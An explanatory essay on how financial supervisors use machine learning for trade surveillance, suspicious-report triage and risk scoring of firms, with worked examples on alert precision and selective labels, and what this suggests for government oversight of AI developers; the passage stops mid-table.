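# What financial regulators' use of machine learning teaches governments that oversee AI developers with AI

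## What financial supervisors do and why AI oversight is compared with it

Financial supervisors are public authorities that continuously monitor banks, insurers, brokers and exchanges. Some are central banks, such as the Bank of England, and others are separate agencies. Many now use machine learning to sort firms' reports, rank firms by risk and search trading records for signs of manipulation. Governments that want to oversee the companies building advanced AI are considering doing something similar, because they have few staff to review a vast amount of technical material and AI tools might help. Financial supervisors started earlier, so these governments can look to their experience to see what works and what goes wrong.

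### Rules, supervision and enforcement

Suppose a mid-sized bank has lent out €10 billion, of which €2 billion went to property developers. Rule-making starts before anyone looks at this bank. A legislature or an authority requires every bank to have enough capital, and more of it for riskier loans. Capital is roughly the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Supervisors follow an individual bank year after year. The bank sends in its figures every quarter, and a small team reads them, meets the managers and sometimes visits. Suppose the team notices that lending to property developers has doubled in two years while the bank still grades nearly all of those loans as safe. It might ask for the loan files, find that the property valuations are out of date, and require the bank to regrade the loans and raise its capital. The bank may not have broken any rule,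 and the public may never hear about it.

Enforcement begins when the authority suspects a breach, for example that managers reported the valuations knowing they were wrong. Investigators then collect evidence, the authority makes a formal decision, and the bank can challenge any fine in court.

A single authority often does all of this, and in practice the activities overlap. Supervision in the strict sense is the continuing oversight of individual firms by an authority that can demand information and require changes. Supervisors rely heavily on the power to demand information, because most of what the team knows about the bank comes from the bank. They also rely heavily on judgement, because they act on concerns about the future. A tool that is accurate enough to tell the team which loan files to open may be far too inaccurate to justify a penalty.

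Better tools also address only part of what makes supervision fail. *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024), a study for the Financial Stability Institute (the training and policy arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks), links the interest in new tools to recent banking stress and to authorities' thin resources. Thin resources slow down assessment, escalation and decisions. But Prenio adds in a footnote that supervisors' willingness to act is a separate problem that technology cannot help with. In the example, a program could have spotted the growth in property lending a year sooner, but somebody would still have had to confront the bank.

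### Suptech, and what a machine-learning model is

Supervisory technology, or suptech, means the data and AI tools that a supervisory authority uses in its own work. The word dates from November 2017, when Ravi Menon, then head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, used it in a speech at a technology festival. The speech, *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0* (Menon, 2017), gave two examples that are still typical. A pattern-recognition system looked for share-trading accounts acting together to push a price up or fake market interest. Another system, then under development, was meant to search the 3,000 or so suspicious transaction reports that financial institutions filed every month to flag possible money laundering or terrorist financing.

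According to the same speech, institutions extracted figures from their databases by hand and typed them into the authority's forms, which the authority then also processed by hand. Much of what Menon promised was to replace this with machine-readable templates and to stop asking for the same data twice. A good deal of suptech still consists of basic improvements to data collection like these.

Supervisors had more data to analyse because of the 2008 financial crisis. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a 2026 brief from a think tank housed at the World Bank, describes how the crisis exposed poor data and analysis, and how authorities responded with a surge of new reporting requirements, then received more reports than they could analyse. Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other price, are an example. Before 2008 nobody in government had a full view of who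 owed what to whom under privately negotiated derivatives. In 2009 the G20 governments agreed that firms should report these contracts to central databases, so that supervisors would have records of individual contracts instead of, at best, totals. Nobody can read millions of contracts, and by 2020 the international standard-setting bodies were recommending that supervisors explore new technology to keep up.

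Machine learning is one way to cope, and the suspicious transaction reports can illustrate how it works. An authority might have 10,000 old reports and files showing which ones led to a case. Engineers describe each report by a set of numbers, such as the amount, the age of the account and the number of countries the money passed through. A training program then gives each of these numbers a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted total is high for reports that led to a case and low for the rest. The result is a machine-learning model, a formula fitted to past examples that turns a new example into a score (such as 0.83) or a label (such as "follow up"). The engineers check the model on old reports that they kept out of the training.

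Somebody then has to choose a cut-off score. A report that scores above it becomes an alert, a case that the tool puts forward for a person to examine. The choice depends more on staffing than on mathematics. If 3,000 reports arrive each month and the staff can look into 300, the cut-off will be set so that a tenth of the reports become alerts.

In older software, by contrast, an official wrote the rule ("flag every cash deposit above €10,000") and could point to it afterwards. A trained model can also repeat the authority's past mistakes. If investigators missed a laundering scheme that had been reported to them, the files list the report among those that led nowhere, and training lowers the scores of similar reports. Some models don't need known outcomes. Engineers fit them to ordinary behaviour, and the models flag whatever departs from it. Large language models, the technology behind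 chatbots and most generative AI, are made by the same kind of fitting on enormous amounts of text. They also produce text, so a supervisor can use one to summarise a filing or answer questions about it.

### How many authorities use these tools

Nearly all of the more active authorities have some suptech. In 2023 the Financial Stability Institute and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements surveyed 50 supervisory authorities. According to Prenio, 47 of them had suptech initiatives under way and 44 had put at least one tool into use. Using a tool does not mean that an authority depends on it.

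The widest count comes from the Cambridge SupTech Lab, a University of Cambridge group that surveys authorities every year and also helps them adopt the technology. Its *State of SupTech Report 2025* found 197 authorities in 140 countries with at least one live tool, up from 54 in 2022, according to Wellington and Resch in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*. Resch works at the Lab. Some of that rise probably comes from surveying more authorities. The report draws on 312 authorities over four years, 148 of which took part in 2025, according to Lehtmets (2025) in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*. The total of 197 must therefore include authorities that the Lab counted in earlier years or found by other means.

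Accounts of the 2025 report differ on what one pair of its figures measures. According to the summary of the CGAP brief, 85 per cent of authorities in advanced economies and 53 per cent in emerging and developing ones use "AI-powered" suptech. The body of the brief and Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) give the same percentages for suptech of any kind, which is almost certainly the right reading. A year earlier, Cambridge SupTech Lab's *State of SupTech Report 2024* (2024) gave 75 and 58 per cent for authorities with one or more suptech applications of any sort in operation, which looks like the same measure. CGAP also reports that only 30 per cent of the 120 emerging-economy authorities surveyed in 2025 were piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis, so it is unlikely that 53 per cent were using them.

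Even on that reading, the figures are weak evidence of a trend. The gap between advanced and emerging economies was 19 percentage points in 2022, 25 in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 32 in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Wellington and Resch's remark that emerging economies are helping to close it. The small number of respondents from advanced economies may partly explain the swings. If 120 of the 148 respondents in 2025 were from emerging economies, about 28 were from advanced ones, and a single authority changing its answer would move the advanced-economy figure by more than three points. The Lab also narrowed its definition of suptech in 2024.

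All of these numbers depend on how suptech is defined. Prenio restricts it to innovative technology such as big data, AI or machine learning. CGAP includes any technology that makes a financial authority more effective, even tools for drafting rules or managing staff. An official of the Bank for International Settlements called suptech a mainstream necessity at a 2025 industry panel, according to FinTech Global's *How SupTech is transforming financial supervision in 2025*. But 12 of the 33 supervisory institutions that the trade journal Central Banking surveyed that year used no suptech. Among the other 21, the most common use was collecting and checking data, and Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation* describes AI as much less widespread than suptech overall.

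Far fewer authorities rely on machine learning than have supervisory technology (suptech). In the Cambridge SupTech Lab's 2024 survey, 33 per cent of authorities were doing initial research on AI tools and 27 per cent were running pilots. Use of generative AI had risen from 8 to 19 per cent in a year, but the Lab places most agencies in the early stages. A 2025 World Bank survey covered 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies, and CGAP notes that none of the 17 African authorities among them used AI in core supervisory work.

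### The comparison with AI oversight

Financial firms are adopting AI faster than their regulators. In 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research institute at the same university, published a survey of 628 organisations. They comprised 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. Of the regulators, 40 per cent were still exploring AI and 2 per cent had reached the most advanced stage, where AI transforms their operations. Among the financial firms, 40 per cent placed themselves in one of the top two stages, National Technology News reports in *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. Each organisation graded itself, and a bank has more reason than a regulator to overstate its progress, so the true gap may be smaller,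 though there is little doubt that firms are ahead.

Much of the difficulty in adopting suptech comes from shortages of money and skilled staff. In the Lab's 2024 survey, 60 per cent of authorities named a shortage of technical IT skills as a barrier, and 51 per cent named budgets. CGAP cites a survey in which nearly nine in ten central banks said recruiting had become harder over the previous five years, particularly in fields such as data science and machine learning.

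A government that oversees AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose models, faces the same difficulty more severely. Public bodies already do parts of this job. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Such bodies compete for specialists with the companies they watch, which pay far more. Those companies can change their products within weeks. They also understand the technology better than anyone in government, whereas a bank using machine learning is usually just one of the technology's many customers. Using AI to keep up is an obvious idea, whether or not governments should supervise AI developers the way they supervise banks.

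"Overseeing AI with AI" can mean quite different jobs, though, and financial experience bears on them unequally.

A developer may have to send an authority its safety plans, test results and incident reports. A language model can summarise these documents, compare them with last year's and point out where a promised test is missing. Finance has close equivalents. Wellington and Resch describe one that a central bank in the Middle East is exploring, built as a prototype by the Pakistani company Abhi. It takes in consumer complaints in Arabic or English, including scans and handwriting, extracts the text, identifies the main themes and produces a structured record with a summary in both languages. As the bank's supervisors found with the property valuations, a tool that works from a firm's documents can find gaps and contradictions in them but cannot independently check whether they are true.

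An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, for example whether it will help a user break into a computer network. The authority, or someone working for it, gives the model tasks and grades the results. AI can help by writing thousands of test questions, playing a persistent attacker and marking the answers. Finance has less to offer here, because supervisors mostly examine institutions through records and interviews. The closest equivalent is probably the "red-teaming" that Menon announced in 2017, in which testers covertly attack a financial institution's live systems to see how its people and technology respond. However, red-teaming uses people to test a firm's defences, while an AI evaluation tests the product itself, often with another AI system as the examiner.

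**Watching AI systems in operation.** Software can scan records of what users ask a model and what the model does, and flag apparent misuse or malfunctions. This closely resembles market surveillance, in which financial authorities examine orders and trades for signs of manipulation or insider dealing. In both cases, there are too many events for people to read and only a few matter, so a model picks out candidates for a person to check. The main difference is who holds the data. Securities laws require exchanges and brokers to keep records of orders and trades and supply them to the authorities. Records of what an AI system does are mostly held by the developer or its business customers, and they contain private conversations and trade secrets. An authority might therefore have to settle for checking how well the developer monitors its own systems. Financial supervisors also do this kind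 of checking when they inspect the surveillance that brokers are required to run.

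## Automated surveillance of trading

Market surveillance probably involves more data than anything else financial supervisors do. In 2024, US exchanges and brokers sent 154 trillion records of orders, trades and related events to a central database, according to the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator. Nobody knows how many of those records come from manipulation or insider dealing, but the share is tiny.

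### From an order to an investigation

Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares. The highest price anyone is bidding is $10.00, and the lowest anyone is asking is $10.03. The trader offers the shares at $10.02 through one broker. The trader then uses a second broker to place an order to buy 50,000 shares at $9.99, with no intention of buying them. Other people see what looks like heavy demand, expect the price to rise and pay $10.02 for the 1,000 shares. A second later the trader cancels the large order.

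FINRA's *Manipulative Trading* defines spoofing as placing an order that isn't genuine on one side of the market to bait other people into trading with an order on the other side. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision.

Both brokers and the exchange must report what happened to each order, including where it went and whether anyone changed or cancelled it. The reports go into the Consolidated Audit Trail, the central database for US shares and listed options. An older reporting system, which regulators still use, covers only completed trades, so the cancelled 50,000-share order would never appear in it.

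Every firm that handles an order gives it an identifier, and the audit trail's software then links these identifiers so that regulators can follow the order from start to finish. The audit trail also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers. In the example, the code shows that the same person placed the small sell order and the large buy order. Neither broker could have seen this, because each had only half of the pattern.

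With the orders linked and time-stamped, software can rebuild the order book, the list of all buy and sell orders waiting at a given moment. The trader's order might turn out to have made up 80 per cent of the visible demand just before the sale.

A simple rule could now raise an alert whenever a customer sells shares and, within two seconds, cancels buy orders for at least ten times as many. The trader in the example cancelled fifty times as many. But the rule would also flag plenty of honest trading. Market makers, firms that continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell, cancel most of their orders because they keep updating those prices. A trained model can therefore score each alert by how closely it resembles past cases that analysts thought worth pursuing.

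An analyst opens the alerts with the highest scores, looks at a chart of the trading, and checks whether the customer has done the same thing before and whether news explains it. If the trading still looks suspicious, investigators ask the brokers for the customer's name, which the audit trail no longer has to include, along with account records and messages. They may also ask the trader for an explanation. The case will probably depend on whether the trader ever meant to buy the 50,000 shares, and the order records offer only indirect evidence of that.

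### The Consolidated Audit Trail

This surveillance depends on having the data in one place, which took the United States a long time and remains controversial. For several decades, regulators asked brokers for trading records on paper forms, called blue sheets because of their colour. An electronic version followed in the late 1980s, and regulators still use it. Different markets had separate audit trails, and the SEC describes combining them as slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single trail. It approved their plan in 2016, and they reported the system complete in July 2024.

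The SEC had expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of $248 million for 2025, then about $156 million for 2026, still nearly three times the original estimate. Some of the overrun comes from trading volumes. The plan assumed about 58 billion records per trading day, but the 2024 total averaged more than 600 billion. In March 2026 the SEC approved further savings, including shorter data retention and the removal of some functions for which regulators had little demand, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

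Privacy has been just as contentious, since the original design would have recorded the name of almost everyone who traded and everything they bought and sold. In 2020 the SEC let the exchanges and FINRA leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In 2025 it let them leave out the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign individuals and companies, and allowed the deletion of customer details already in the database. Surveillance software can still find suspicious patterns because the customer codes remain, but identifying the customer takes a separate request.

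Opponents also dispute whether the SEC had the authority to require the trail and who should pay for it. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the costs. The SEC issued a new order in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in court within days.

In August 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told staff to draft a rule that would repeal Rule 613 and have firms report to the SEC or a body it chooses, using the existing infrastructure. He also asked staff to look at funding the consolidated audit trail from the SEC's government budget or from transaction fees, according to Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*, which quotes his instructions. In November the SEC proposed repealing the rule, as Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. The proposal would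 put the trail under the SEC's direct control, according to Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

The proposed repeal would keep a central record of trading but change who runs it. The industry wanted this. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms, blames the current arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns, and asks for funding to come through the SEC's budget request to Congress. That would make the SEC answerable for the costs, but it would also let Congress weaken surveillance by cutting the budget.

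### Rules, trained models and anomaly detection

Anyone can check whether software correctly applies a written rule, such as the one about cancelled orders. But fixed thresholds cause problems. A two-second limit may be sensible on a quiet day and a poor choice when prices are moving fast, and a trader who works out the limit can evade it by waiting three seconds.

A supervised model learns from labelled past cases. For spoofing, these would be episodes of trading that analysts have marked as suspicious or harmless. The trained model might weigh the size of the cancelled orders, their distance from the best price, their timing and the state of the market together, with no single threshold. However, it will probably miss a scheme unlike any of its examples.

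Anomaly detection, which flags departures from ordinary trading, doesn't need examples of abuse. If an account has bought €2,000 of large-company shares every few months for years, then spends €80,000 on options in a small drug company two days before a takeover bid, the purchase stands out without any rule about small drug companies.

This method suits insider dealing better than spoofing. Spoofing can be recognised from the pattern of orders, but an insider's purchase looks like anyone else's and is illegal only because of what the buyer knew. Surveillance can therefore detect only circumstantial signs, such as unusual size, good timing, or a connection to somebody who had the information.

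But unusual trading isn't necessarily abusive, and sometimes all trading is unusual. In March 2026, during a shock to energy prices, British MPs asked Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), how the authority would know if there was unusual trading in UK markets. Rathi replied that there was unusual trading because of the environment, citing the previous day's very wide swings in government bond prices, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). An anomaly detector fitted to calm months would have produced a very large number of alerts that day, when somebody with inside knowledge could have made the most money.

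### FINRA's move to deep learning

FINRA started by using machine learning on a narrow problem, "mini-manipulation", in which a trader moves the price of a share to profit on options linked to it. A senior FINRA official said in Markets Media's *Finra Taps AI to Stop 'Mini Manipulation'* (2018) that the program's alerts were getting better as staff trained it.

By January 2022 FINRA had converted 11 of its rule-based patterns into eight deep-learning models, which covered most of its surveillance for manipulation. Deep learning uses many layers of simple calculations, with weights in every layer that are adjusted during training. The models were part of a programme that looked for spoofing, mini-manipulation, wash sales (trades with oneself to fake activity) and trades meant to shift a share's closing price. FINRA was then processing more than 200 billion market events a day. Susan Tibbs,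 who ran its manipulation surveillance, and C.K. Chow, who led a team of ten data scientists, explained the change in FINRA's *Deep Learning* (2022), an interview on FINRA's own podcast.

Chow's team borrowed an idea from image recognition. Chow reasoned that if a person can see from a chart why some trading is suspicious, a model can detect the same thing. So the team spent a lot of time working out how to draw the charts. The analysts who review the models' alerts also use these charts.

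The shortage of labels was harder to overcome. FINRA had many examples of some kinds of manipulation and few of others. Where it had few, its data scientists searched for more or constructed artificial ones. Chow admitted that the first version of every model was imperfect, but expected the models to improve as labels accumulated. Artificial examples are risky because they can only reflect what the staff already think manipulation looks like.

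Chow also asked how anyone knows that such a model works. A tester can check a rule-based system by comparing its code with the written rule. A deep-learning model has no written rule to check against, so FINRA had to devise new procedures for testing models before it used them and for monitoring them afterwards.

When FINRA's project started, brokers had only just begun reporting to the Consolidated Audit Trail, and the data were still too erratic for training. The team trained the models on older data and later switched them to the trail. The new data were more detailed, which changed the models' outputs, so the team had to adjust and retune the models. Outputs can change in this way even when trading doesn't, which is a good reason for any authority to retest its models whenever firms change how they report.

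People control the retraining. Analysts review the alerts, discuss them with the data scientists and propose training examples to add or remove. Tibbs did not expect FINRA to ever automate this process. Manual retraining keeps a person responsible for what the models flag as suspicious.

The interview is good evidence that an authority can run deep learning at this scale, but the only evidence on whether the models catch more manipulation is the opinion of the people who built them. The interview gives no figures for how many alerts turned out to be real or how the models compared with the rules they replaced. FINRA has kept using the approach. According to a later account by FINRA, many AI algorithms now review the hundreds of billions of events it receives each day, and staff investigate the suspicious ones or refer them to other agencies. In a progress report, FINRA (2026) says it has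 also embedded generative AI tools in its work.

### Starting from the trader

Authorities traditionally look for insider dealing by starting from an event. When a company announces a takeover and its share price jumps, for example, the authority lists everyone who bought shares in the previous weeks. Most of them had ordinary reasons for buying, and the authority can rarely tell from a single announcement which buyers had inside information and which were lucky.

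Analysts in the SEC's Market Abuse Unit, which dates from 2010, also work in the other direction, starting from traders and searching years of records for people whose trades succeed improbably often across different companies. They also look for groups of people who repeatedly make the same well-timed trades, which may point to a shared source. Blue-sheet data suit this work because they include customers' names, addresses and employers. The data leave out cancelled orders, but insider dealing takes place through completed trades.

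Success alone is weak evidence of insider trading, even over many trades. Suppose a trader has a 50 per cent chance of being on the right side of an announcement by luck. The chance of getting ten out of ten is then 1 in 1,024, but if 100,000 people each traded before ten announcements, about 98 of them would get all ten right by luck. Investigators therefore still have to find out how the trader could have got the information.

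Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, uses a system called Market Analysis and Intelligence, which takes in live feeds from the country's share markets and raises alerts during the trading day. Like FINRA, ASIC can do this because it receives individual orders and trades. Supervisors in other fields often collect totals on standard forms. *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, a World Bank paper by Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025), argues that these supervisors will get very little, if anything, from AI until they collect the underlying data.

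More authorities announced plans for AI in late 2026. In October Michael Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US derivatives markets, said the agency was building AI to police them (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). In November the executive director of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) spoke at an event in Paris about its ambitions for AI and the obstacles (Paperjam, *L’IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026), a December article on ESMA and the National Futures Association, which oversees US derivatives firms, reported that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications. These announcements show interest in AI but include no results.

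### Why most alerts are false

A detection tool's precision is the share of its alerts that are real breaches, and its recall is the share of real breaches that produce an alert. When breaches are rare, a tool can have high recall but very low precision.

If 100 of 1,000,000 trading events are abusive, a tool with 90 per cent recall will catch 90 of them. If the tool also has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it will wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent events. Analysts will then receive 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are real, so the tool's precision is about 0.9 per cent.

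In general, if b is the share of events that are abusive (the base rate), r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With perfect recall, the tool in this example would catch all 100 abusive events, but its precision would rise only to 1 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate helps much more, as the table shows. The last column assumes that an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert.

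| False-positive rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 3,363 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% | 363 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 63 |

The top row represents about two years' work for one person, and the bottom row less than two weeks'. But the table makes the stricter settings look better than they usually would be, because it holds recall at 90 per cent. Raising the cut-off score to reduce false alerts will usually remove some real ones too. If recall falls to 60 per cent at the strictest setting, precision is 37.5 per cent, which is still manageable for the analysts, but 40 of the 100 abusive events go unnoticed.

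If the software scored each of FINRA's 200 billion daily events separately, even the strictest setting, a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, would produce 20 million false alerts a day, which is far too many to investigate. Surveillance software therefore has to group events into larger units, such as everything one customer did in one company's shares over ten minutes, and score those.

The example also assumes that there were exactly 100 abusive events, but no authority knows the true number. An authority can estimate precision by following up its alerts, but to estimate recall it needs to know how much abuse it missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged events helps little. With 10 missed cases among nearly 990,000 unflagged events, a sample of 10,000 would contain an average of 0.1 missed cases. Testers can run old, proven cases or invented ones through the tool, but these may not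 resemble the abuse it currently misses.

Some authorities try to measure abuse in the market as a whole. The FCA publishes "market cleanliness" statistics, which track how often suspicious price movements or trading come before important announcements. Rathi told MPs that these had been improving, but the FCA had recently changed its method. It would also be hard to tell from the statistics which tool had caused an improvement.

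### Tips from industry

At the same hearing in March 2026, Steve Smart, who jointly heads enforcement and market oversight at the FCA, said that the authority receives about 7 billion transaction reports a year and uses technology to help staff search them. Most of its market-abuse leads, he said, nevertheless come from suspicious transaction and order reports, which UK rules require firms to file when they suspect that a client or employee has abused the market. According to the Treasury Committee, the FCA had received just under 4,000 of these in the previous year.

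The FCA has the data, the software and years of practice, but it still relies mainly on firms to report what they have seen. This counts against the expectation that an authority will find most wrongdoing by running algorithms over a huge database. Rathi said that firms' reports very often lead to prosecutions, and that the FCA publicly thanks firms whose tip-offs lead to an enforcement outcome.

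Firms do have the advantage of information that the FCA's transaction reports lack. A broker may know that a client works for the company whose shares the client has just bought, or may have a recording of the phone call in which the client placed the order. The reports also cover only completed trades, so on their own they can't reveal spoofing.

But some tips from industry may have begun with software. Many firms run their own surveillance systems, and a compliance officer at a broker may have checked an alert and then reported it to the FCA. The FCA's figures don't separate these reports from ones that began with an employee's suspicion. The figures are therefore stronger evidence for placing detection close to the people who know the client than for or against machines' ability to detect abuse. Smart also gave no count of leads from the FCA's own analysis and no success rates for either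 source, so the evidence doesn't show which is better value.

Algorithms can also be useful after a tip arrives. If firms report 1,000 cases and 200 are real, the tool from the first row of the table, with its 90 per cent recall and 1 per cent false-positive rate, flags 180 real cases and 8 innocent ones, a precision of about 96 per cent. The same tool was nearly useless on a million ordinary events because only one in 10,000 was real, compared with one in five here. In practice its precision would be somewhat lower, because innocent trades that worried a compliance officer look more suspicious than average and the tool would wrongly flag more than 1 per cent of them.

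When a broker reports a client, the FCA can also use its own data to check whether that client traded through other brokers, or whether somebody at the same address made the same trade. FCA software already links people, firms and addresses to find networks of financial crime, and the authority was about to try a system from the US company Palantir for that work. Tips can improve the detection tools as well. When an exchange or another regulator sent FINRA an example of suspicious trading, staff used to have to work out which rule to change. Now they can add the example to the training data, Chow said in the FINRA interview.

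Some abuse is visible only to the authority. The spoofer at the start of this section used two brokers, and neither had reason to report anything. A system that relied on tips would miss that trader, and the missed case would not appear in any count of where leads come from. This is probably the best argument for central detection, and it can't be tested with the FCA's figures. The FCA has refused investment managers' request to be exempted from reporting their transactions, which suggests that it values the data. Rathi said that the FCA would lose sight of 56 per cent of their activity if it agreed.

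Authorities depend on firms even more where the data are poor. Rathi told MPs that crypto trading platforms will have to do more of the surveillance, because regulators lack the information-sharing agreements with other countries that they have for shares. Data on how people use AI systems are more like crypto data than share data, because no public body has a linked record of activity across companies.

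The FCA's next plans for AI concern case handling. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reports that, in a draft speech for October 2026, Rathi suggested AI agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, with people keeping the difficult judgements. An agent that reads a firm's report, pulls the client's other trades and lists what is missing would handle a few thousand cases a year, and an analyst could check its work against the file.

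## Risk scores and document-reading tools in the supervision of firms

Supervisors can't examine every firm closely. Dohotaru and colleagues point out that even authorities in rich countries lack the staff to assess every risky activity at a single institution. Most supervisors therefore aim for risk-based supervision, spending most of their staff time on the firms and activities that look most dangerous. This works only if an authority can tell which firms are dangerous before it visits them. Many authorities use a risk score for this, a number that ranks firms by the estimated likelihood or severity of a problem.

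### Building a risk score

Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 small lenders and can inspect 100 of them a year. It first has to choose the outcome that its risk score will predict. If only three lenders fail in a typical year, there are very few examples for training a model to predict bankruptcy. Inspectors find serious breaches more often, so the authority might choose those instead. The model will then predict what inspectors tend to find, which may differ from what is wrong with a lender.

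The model's inputs have to be things the authority knows before a visit, such as growth in lending, late returns and customer complaints. If lenders usually raise their reserves after a bad inspection, a model that includes those higher reserves will do well on old cases, because the increase resulted from the finding, but badly on new ones, where it hasn't happened yet.

Training then sets the weights. In logistic regression, a common and simple method, the result might look like this:

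score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3 + 1.2G + 0.6L + 0.9C

G is 1 if lending grew by more than 30 per cent in a year, L is the number of late returns, and C is 1 if complaints doubled. A lender with none of these signs scores 0.05, which means a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach. A fast-growing lender with two late returns scores 0.35.

Many authorities prefer random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees. Each tree splits the lenders into smaller and smaller groups, so it can capture patterns such as late returns mattering only when a lender is growing fast. Whatever the method, the engineers should test the model on a later year than those in the training data, because the authority will also use it on later years.

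A regulator that can make 100 visits sets its cut-off at the hundredth lender in the ranking. The likelihood of a breach alone is a poor guide to which lenders to visit. A lender with a 35 per cent chance of a serious breach and €20 million of deposits probably matters less than one with a 5 per cent chance and €2 billion. Multiplying the chance by the deposits gives €7 million for the small lender and €100 million for the large one. Lenders that just miss a visit might get a cheaper check, such as a letter asking for their loan files.

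Some ratings involve little or no model training. Prenio describes a rating system for banks and insurers in which an outside IT company wrote the software but the supervisors defined and calibrated the parameters themselves. The authority uses the ratings to decide where to send its staff. Another authority's platform scores firms' cyber security using incident reports and the firms' own answers to questionnaires.

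Supervisors can choose weights to cover dangers that haven't happened yet, but nobody knows whether those weights are right until somebody compares them with outcomes. Trained models can't be relied on to spot problems whose causes never appeared in past data, and Prenio warns that supervisors who don't understand this may expect them to.

### Loans, suspicious transactions and directors

Lenders grade their loans by how much they expect to lose on them, and must set money aside to cover those losses. A lender that grades a bad loan as safe looks more profitable than it is. Inspectors traditionally check the grades by reading a sample of loan files.

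One authority that Prenio interviewed uses a machine-learning tool to check a lender's whole portfolio for misclassified loans, much faster than staff could check even a random sample. The authority oversees many small banks and other lenders, and the unit responsible for them now depends on the tool. The Central Bank of Brazil's ADAM tool does the same job, according to *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) for the G20. ADAM identifies borrowers on whom lenders have understated their losses, and supervisors can then demand larger reserves.

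Using a model to check every loan helps most when misclassified loans are rare. Suppose a lender has 20,000 loans and has misclassified 200 of them. Inspectors who open 100 files at random will find one, on average. A model that catches 80 per cent of the misclassified loans and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will flag 556 loans, 160 of them correctly. Inspectors who open 100 of those files will find about 29 misclassified loans instead of one, even though most of the flags are wrong.

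Another tool in Prenio's study analyses the suspicious transaction reports that financial institutions file. It links the people and companies named in different reports, looks for clusters, and shows which institutions the members of each cluster used. If five reports from three banks all lead to companies at the same address, supervisors learn of a connection that no single report contains. They can then ask why one of those banks opened most of the accounts.

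The best figures for network analysis come from a simulation. In Project Aurora, the BIS's innovation arm generated artificial payment data that included money laundering. The BIS reports that models analysing networks across institutions found up to three times as many complex schemes as traditional rules did, with up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms. Real money laundering may be harder to detect than the simulated schemes.

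Supervisors also have to approve bank directors and senior executives, who fill in long questionnaires about their experience, other jobs and past legal trouble. One authority's tool translates the answers and highlights possible problems before a supervisor reads them. It might flag a candidate who offers the bank 15 days a year and already sits on six other boards. Such a tool can find worrying or inconsistent answers, but it will probably miss lies that are consistent with each other.

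Some authorities combine several of these functions. Prenio describes an early warning system with one program that flags submissions for review, another that predicts risks from firms' regular returns, a third that searches the web for signs of trouble and a fourth that maps connections between firms. Supervisors of investment funds use the system daily, mainly for the program that flags submissions.

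### The SEC's scoring of investment advisers

The SEC combines document-reading and risk scoring in its work on investment advisers, firms that manage money or give investment advice for a fee. Advisers must file a form that includes a plain-language brochure on their fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. Thousands file one, and much of the relevant information is in prose.

Scott Bauguess, then an economist at the SEC, explained the agency's method in a 2017 speech. Software first sorted the language in the filings into topics and measured its tone, without human labels. SEC staff then used the results of past examinations to train a model that linked those topics and tones to trouble. In tests on past data, the model was five times better than chance at identifying language that could merit a referral to the enforcement division. Bauguess warned that many of the flagged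 filings had innocent explanations.

As with trading alerts, most of the flags could still be false. If 2 per cent of all filings deserved a referral, only about 10 per cent of flagged filings would deserve one.

The training data are a bigger worry. In those years the SEC examined roughly 10 to 15 per cent of advisers annually, and it chose many of them because they already looked risky. The model therefore learned to identify risky advisers largely from those that examiners had already suspected.

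### Why inspection records mislead

Inspection records contain results only for firms that somebody chose to inspect. This is the selective-label problem, and it can make a model's predictions wrong even if every inspector does a perfect job.

Suppose two groups each contain 500 firms, and 10 per cent of the firms in each group, or 50, are breaking the rules. For historical reasons, inspectors visit half of group A and a tenth of group B, and they catch every breach at the firms they visit.

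| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in breach | 50 | 50 |
| Firms visited | 250 | 50 |
| Breaches found | 25 | 5 |
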